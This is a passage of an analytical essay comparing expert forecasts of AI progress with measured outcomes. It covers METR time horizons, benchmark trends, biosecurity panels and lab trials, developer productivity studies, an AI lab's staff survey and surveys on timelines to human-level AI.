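*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. The institute chose people policymakers would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, each person gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and explains their reasoning in writing. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

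The published figure is usually the median of the experts' own medians, which leaves out both how much the experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

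A comment below the institute's post makes the error look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When the institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Scores on small tests jump like this, so a panel forecasting them should give wide ranges. Even so, the experts' median forecast for 2030 was only four more problems solved in five years.

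The panel's best-known short-range forecast concerns "time horizons", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do self-contained software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%, and is always shorter.

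If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. Those two figures imply a *k* of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. The hours measure how difficult a task is for people. They are not the time for which a model can work alone, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

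The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of what the longest measured 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had occurred in under three weeks.

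The final figure will very probably exceed the medians. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026).

The experts' median almost exactly matches an extrapolation of an old trend. METR originally estimated that horizons double about every seven months. From 20 April to the end of December is about 8.4 months, so a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or 3.4 hours. A doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace, would give 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4), or 6.4 hours. On this question the panel seems to have added nothing to a trend that was already out of date, though its answer may have come from quite different reasoning and the match may be a coincidence.

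### How well have the trends held?

Trend extrapolation has also produced some bad forecasts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that horizons had doubled steadily, about every seven months, since 2019. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year at the historical rate and 6.5-fold at the 2025 rate, so using the historical rate to forecast a year of growth at the 2025 pace would have given about half the true figure. *METR Time Horizons* later gave a growth rate of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

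Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon automate AI research, projected that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with the 80% horizon reaching about four hours by the end of 2025. The best measured value was still 1.5 hours the following April. The scenario also projected a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best model had about 75%. ryan_greenblatt had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible because laboratories were greatly expanding one kind of training, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. The trend did accelerate in 2025, but by less than some well-informed people expected.

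Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how an expert can use a trend. Cotra came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey and now works at METR. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the best 50% horizon in January was about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because she knew growth might have sped up, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, and her 80th percentile at 40 hours.

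In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She had adjusted the extrapolation in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. This is a single forecast, but one might want an expert for this kind of adjustment.

#### Where the line bent

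In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for the bend systematically. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tests eight kinds of curve on four measures, including the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date and used it to predict later scores. They then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the test, judging the curves mainly by their accuracy over the next six months. This is much closer to real forecasting than fitting a curve to the whole record.

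Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. Two lines fitted them best, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, there was a jump, and progress was then two to three times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line would have been wrong about 2025, but could have switched to the new line after a few releases.

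Nobody knew in early 2024 that a second line would follow, and the test does not establish the shape of the new trend. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, and these curves quickly diverge. One of the eight candidates reaches infinity at a finite date. The fourth measure, built from the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at a working program and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

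The Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen above its earlier trend again. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous record of 169.

Trend extrapolation did better at predicting AI's forecasting ability. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the scores of AI systems on ForecastBench in a straight line. Scores were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year, and the best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.02. The paper projected that models would draw level in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had probably reached parity, which was well within that range. Good Judgment disputes that result, but even if the objection is right, a two-year range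 was reasonable for a projection based on such a short record.

#### What the line measures

A measured trend also depends on the test used to measure it. METR expanded its tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, and METR (2026) attributes most of the resulting changes in past estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which is still very few. The 95% range for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Questions such as "What will the best 50% horizon be in December?" can therefore become unanswerable when models exceed what the test can measure. The November update added much longer tasks.

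Two recent reanalyses reach different conclusions about the size of the problem because they address different questions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which are guesses or come from very few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time might also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

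The statistician William Fithian questions whether every doubling of an AI time horizon reflects the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) uses results from 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take humans longer. He finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes without the model improving much. This is a reason to distrust a single exponential across the whole period, but it cannot easily explain the acceleration of 2025, because that happened above 30 minutes, where each doubling is harder.

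These disputes matter for decisions. In late 2025 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It called this an "on-trend improvement" and judged that the risk was low and would stay low if trends held. An evaluator who relies on a trend needs someone to watch for changes in it. Experts could help, for instance if they know that a laboratory is changing how it trains models, but the results so far do not show that panels are good at predicting such changes.

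### First achievements

Forecasters can extrapolate a benchmark score from past scores, but they have no such record for the first gold-level result at the Olympiad or the first major theorem proved with AI, so they have to judge how far away an unfamiliar threshold is. The tournament's 2.3% for Olympiad gold was the lowest probability that either group gave to any of the four AI outcomes.

In 2025, the expert panel estimated the chance of a much harder achievement, AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

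On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the proof meets the panel's condition of substantial help from AI. It came little more than a year after the panel had forecast that such a proof would take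 15 years.

A single outcome cannot show that the 60% forecast was right because it was above half, or wrong because the proof came so soon. It could refute only a forecast of 0%. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04, one of 60% scores 0.16 and one of 30% scores 0.49. The optimists therefore scored best, but they would have done so even if they had been guessing.

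The outcome can still be evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose that before the proof someone thought an 81% forecaster and a 30% forecaster equally likely to have the right probability. The proof was 81/30, or 2.7, times as likely if the first was right. That person should now think it about 73% likely that the first was right, which is a real change but far from conclusive.

The date counts somewhat against the median expert and more against the sceptics. If the chance was the same each year, 60% over 15 years means about 6% a year, and about 7% for the first 15 months. On the same assumption, the 81% forecaster gave those months about 13% and the 30% forecaster about 3%, so the ratio between them is now more than four to one. But the panellists may not have thought the chance was constant. Someone who expected AI to improve for years before it could tackle such a problem would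 have put less than 7% on those months, so the date would count even more against them.

Testing whether an expert's 60% forecasts are calibrated requires many of them. If ten independent events each have a 60% chance, anywhere from three to nine can happen without much surprise. With 100 events, the share that happen will usually fall between 50 and 70%. First achievements in AI are too few and too closely related for this. If AI systems become much better at mathematics, they may solve several famous problems in the same year, and a panel that underestimated the chance of one will have underestimated the chances of all of them.

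An organiser could learn more from such questions by asking for probabilities at several dates, which would show whether a forecaster expected the large achievement soon. Asking about smaller achievements along the way would also provide earlier outcomes to score.

### Effects in the world

AI Digest's respondents were less accurate about business, risk and public opinion than about benchmarks. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure, a lower share than on any other question.

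The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The companies' revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the newer figure, their median would have been about $22 billion, so stale data may account for roughly half of the shortfall in proportional terms. The rest came from growth that few people expected. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the newer figure. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so extrapolating the trend also produced forecasts that were too low.

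Respondents also forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4% in 2024. The median forecast was 2% and the result was about 0.6%, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate. Respondents who cared about AI seem to have expected the public to start caring too, although Epoch AI suspects that many picked a round number.

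The remaining questions were whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in four areas. The median forecasts were a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI raised the first three ratings. It removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so that question was never resolved.

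The average Brier score on the three resolved questions was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to say much, but the error on weapons is informative. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but they underestimated the possibility that a model would give meaningful help to someone with basic training, which could also raise the rating. A company decides these ratings under rules it wrote and can change, so a forecaster has to predict the company's conduct as well as what its models can do.

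Forecasters of real-world effects often lack a reliable estimate of the current value. When the expert panel forecast the share of American work hours that would involve help from generative AI in 2030, the organisers showed them a current value of 2% from an economics paper. A later version of that paper gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6%. The median forecast was 18%, nine times the figure the experts saw but less than three times the top of the revised range. Nobody can extend a trend with much confidence when its latest value is so uncertain. A panel has the same difficulty, though its members may know from their own workplaces that the published number looks odd.

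Benchmark scores do not reliably show how well models do real work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update found a similar contrast. Models kept improving exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

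Even a forecaster who knew next year's benchmark scores exactly would have to judge how much of that ability carries over to ordinary work and how fast companies will adopt it. No established formula predicts either from benchmark scores, so expert judgment looks promising here. But the revenue and public-concern forecasts were wrong in opposite directions, so organisers cannot simply tell experts to expect larger effects.

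AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its users' work. It stopped taking forecasts on 25 January. The organisers can score the forecasts once the year ends, and a second year of results will help show whether the good benchmark forecasts of 2025 reflected skill. Scoring a simple trend line on the same questions would make the results much more useful.

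## Trials and tests that compared expert opinion with measurement

Officials and companies also ask experts what AI can do today, or what difference it already makes, although a test or trial could often answer the question. In a few cases researchers have collected both expert opinions and measurements, and the opinions mostly matched the measurements poorly.

### Rating AI without running it

The OECD had computer scientists rate AI on its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests reading and everyday mathematics, in 2016 and again in 2021. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the second round. Working online, 11 experts rated their confidence that AI could answer each of 113 test questions, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25. They had to imagine a research team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test.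 The experts then discussed the results for four hours and could change their answers.

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy, a wide range for an estimate of existing capabilities. The experts disagreed so much on the mathematics questions that the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI.

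Baret and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to experts interpreting the task differently. Some judged whether AI could answer these particular questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a broader skill. The experts also knew different things. Nobody can follow the thousands of published measures of AI performance, and a language specialist may have missed recent progress in computer vision. In discussion, the experts often found that they agreed about what AI could do, and they said how they would change their ratings, but they did not update their survey answers. The OECD never got adequate agreement in the numerical ratings.

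The OECD also had trouble assembling a larger panel. It approached about 190 people to rate AI on a school science test, and 33 finished. Among experienced scientists, more than half of those offered only an €800 fee completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report.

The experts kept citing published test results to justify their ratings, so the OECD began using such results directly. Experts now help find and interpret the results, and design the scales that make them readable for policymakers. This seems the right division of labour for a settled question. Relying on expert ratings made more sense in 2021, when there was often no finished system to test, only techniques that a team might have adapted.

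Measured ratings go out of date too. The OECD finalised the ratings in the trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in November 2024, so they don't cover the two years of progress since then. It has since used these indicators to build a measure of how exposed different occupations are to AI, and intends that measure to look 5 to 10 years ahead.

### A threshold that experts expected after 2030

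A panel's mistake about current AI matters more when the panel is also estimating a danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. More than half of the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked participants for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change in 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached some capability by early 2026.

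The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

In the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Because the forecasts suggested that this threshold mattered, the researchers worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to test current models against it. They found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the virologists' level by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks models had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, which concerned long written answers about biological threats.

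Models have kept doing well on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model's score on the text-only questions as 52%, compared with a reference score of 21.1% for human experts. The model tied with another for third place out of 13. The text-only score doesn't cover the questions with images, but an expert who knew these results could hardly still place the threshold in the 2030s.

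So this panel spent effort on a question that a test could answer, and got it wrong by at least five years. The error does not directly discredit the 1.5%, because someone can misjudge when AI will reach a capability and still be right about how dangerous it would be. But it does make the 0.3% hard to use. Let *q* be the probability that AI meets the condition in time, and *x* the risk if it doesn't. A forecaster who accepts both figures must believe that

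0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *x*.

Since *x* cannot be negative, *q* can be at most 20%. Once a test shows that AI has met the condition, *q* becomes 100% and the forecaster's overall estimate should rise to 1.5%. A group's medians need not fit this equation exactly, but anyone who quoted the 0.3% after April 2025 was quoting an estimate based on the assumption that the models were probably weaker.

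### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers virologists' questions well may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers.

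The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants got safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

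Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict these results before they were known, as Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, recount:

| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
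|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast implied that about 21 of the people with AI would succeed. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. The panel was small, though, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the virologists may have forgotten how hard these procedures are for a beginner.

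It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated how much AI helps, because so few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect well. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues also misjudged the difficulty, having planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

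Other measures favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, against 55% of those without, and the AI group got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. Using it, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

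The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, and the virologists' medians imply an increase of a third. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates but closest to the ratio of 1.4. All the groups' implied effects fall inside the range, so the trial cannot show which group understood AI best. It shows much more clearly that most forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks are.

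A model that had matched top virologists on a test helped beginners very little. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture of what they were working on. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

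Experts had underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated what people would achieve with it in the laboratory. Trying to correct the first error by telling the panel to expect more from AI would have made the second one worse.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

As they worked, participants in the biology trial who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Experienced programmers in another trial did not correct their beliefs as the biology participants with AI had.

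*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks and were paid $150 an hour. METR also told 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts about the design and paid them more the closer their forecasts were to the result.

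| Source | Change in working time with AI | A task that takes an hour without AI would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The 95% range for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which is consistent with a small slowdown but not with anything close to the forecasts. Economists and machine-learning experts made nearly the same mistake despite their very different expertise, so averaging their answers would not have helped.

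The developers were, however, quite good at forecasting how long particular tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. This pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition. Developers find out every day how long a job took, but they never find out how long the same job would have taken by the other method, so they can't learn the difference from years of practice.

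Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The projects were large and old, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that AI could add little. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions and spent time cleaning up the code. These conditions are unusual, and the researchers say AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) considers the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the slowdown itself.

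In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is clearly different from zero.

METR does not trust these figures, because too many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they would hate to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have driven some people away.

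Given the new data, AI probably now speeds up these developers. The experts' forecasts were still wrong, because they concerned a particular trial with the tools of early 2025. The new data also do not show that developers have become better at judging their own speed, which is what matters to anyone who relies on surveys.

### Asking the laboratory's own staff

AI companies do rely on such surveys to answer a more serious question, whether a model can do the work of an AI researcher. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that no one could manage its risks. Anthropic used to answer this question mainly with tests, but its models had reached the top scores on most of them, so for its February 2026 risk report it relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6.

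METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was 45%, although only the 1% estimates would support a claim that the risk is very low.

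Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up on only one kind of answer can bias the result. METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

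The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Employees learned from its title and opening that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether a stricter tier of its safety rules applied. The main question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR wanted neutral wording, more respondents, and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a whole field of research. The staff survey added little support. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not ask for any redactions.

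Other surveys suggest that more respondents would not be enough. METR (2026) notes that Anthropic polled fewer than 20 people for the official documentation of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 130 for its later Mythos model. METR itself surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ if, for example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build a chart that would not have been worth an afternoon's work. Respondents also gave noticeably different answers to two questions about value that should have produced equivalent ones.

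METR's own employees claimed the smallest gains. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the developer trial and corrected their estimates accordingly. If so, experts can learn from other people's measurements even where their own experience teaches them little. METR would prefer companies to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge a whole team's output better than individuals judge their own. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. The developer trial is the only study METR knows of that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

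### When a measurement is not enough

Still, a measurement does not always answer a decision-maker's question. The biology trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, when better models were available. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. They gave every participant a working laboratory and split the process into separate tasks, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain the equipment and carry out the whole project. It also lasted eight weeks, and someone with bad intentions could take longer.

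Trials of AI may also get harder to run, because they need people who work without AI, and METR found that such people are becoming scarce and expensive. Tests are quicker and cheaper, but we learned little about beginners from virology questions written by experts. No ethical trial could measure how often AI leads to an epidemic.

Expert judgment can add to measurement in these cases. METR knew which developers and tasks were missing from its second trial, so it could say that the trial probably underestimated the speedup. This expert opinion about the measurement is more useful than either the raw figure or the developers' impressions. The biosecurity panel was also useful before any of its forecasts resolved, because the researchers learned from its answers which test was worth running.

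Experts are also needed to translate a test score into a level of risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes a simple model that combines historical cases, base rates and expert estimates. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how trial results would change their estimates. The median forecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the biology trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. When the forecasters learned the real results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and they agreed with each other more. It is not known whether they also became more accurate.

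Such figures warrant caution. In the earlier study, experts estimated that a good enough score on a written test would raise the risk to 1.5%. The later panel answered after o3 had achieved that score, yet it put the baseline risk at only 0.3%, even though it defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. Its estimate for a fivefold improvement in actual laboratory work was also lower than the earlier panel's estimate for the written test. The panels had different members, and the later one may have decided that the test mattered less than people had thought. Even so, an official who had planned around the 1.5% would have relied on an estimate that similar experts no longer seemed to hold.

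Forecasters can also extrapolate from an old measurement until someone makes a new one. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. With groups of the same size, that would mean about five people in 2026 and eight in 2030, compared with the five who succeeded without AI in 2025. A trial that small could not distinguish these forecasts from no effect, so a useful repeat would need to include many more participants or give them more time to finish.

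## Surveys and panels on human-level AI and AI catastrophe

No experiment can establish when AI will be better than people at every kind of work, or whether it will one day kill most people. Nearly all estimates of both come from surveys and panels. Few of these estimates can be checked against outcomes yet, but organisers can still examine them by asking the same question in different words, repeating it in later years, or seeing whether people who disagree persuade each other.

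### Dates for human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal, and 15% of those invited took part. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone chose to use it.

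| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| Even chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |

Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Yet the pooled answers put the milestone for occupations 69 years after the one for tasks, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years. No respondent was inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions. But an official who wanted the chance of human-level AI by 2047 would get 50% from the question about tasks and a much lower figure from the question about occupations.

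Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about how slowly employers adopt machines, although they were instructed to ignore adoption.

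The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, such as 20 years ahead, and the other half gave dates for set probabilities, such as 50%. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally and published a date of 2047. The first format alone would have given a date of about 2057, and the second about 2040.

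A probability used for planning should not depend on which of two equivalent questions the experts answered. I interpret "50% by 2047" as a sign that many AI researchers take the possibility of human-level AI this century seriously, but I think the date could be off by decades in either direction.

Changes between the surveys are easier to interpret than the dates, because the wording stayed the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year. Over the next 14 months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. These last two shifts were proportionally similar. The expected wait fell by a little over a third for both, from 38 years to 24 for high-level machine intelligence and from 142 to 93 for full automation.

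Good forecasters revise their forecasts after surprising news. It seems odd, though, that researchers hardly changed their minds about what AI would do next. For 32 narrower tasks that both surveys covered, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them the date moved later.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates, and now centre on the 2030s. They think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence. But researchers, traders and modellers all read about the same new AI systems, so their errors are probably correlated. Steady movement in one direction is also a warning sign, because forecasters who can tell that next year's date will be earlier should already have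 moved this year's.

The survey's respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three years later. This fits the benchmark forecasts from 2022, in which experts expected too little progress, although one early success does not prove the survey's forecast wrong.

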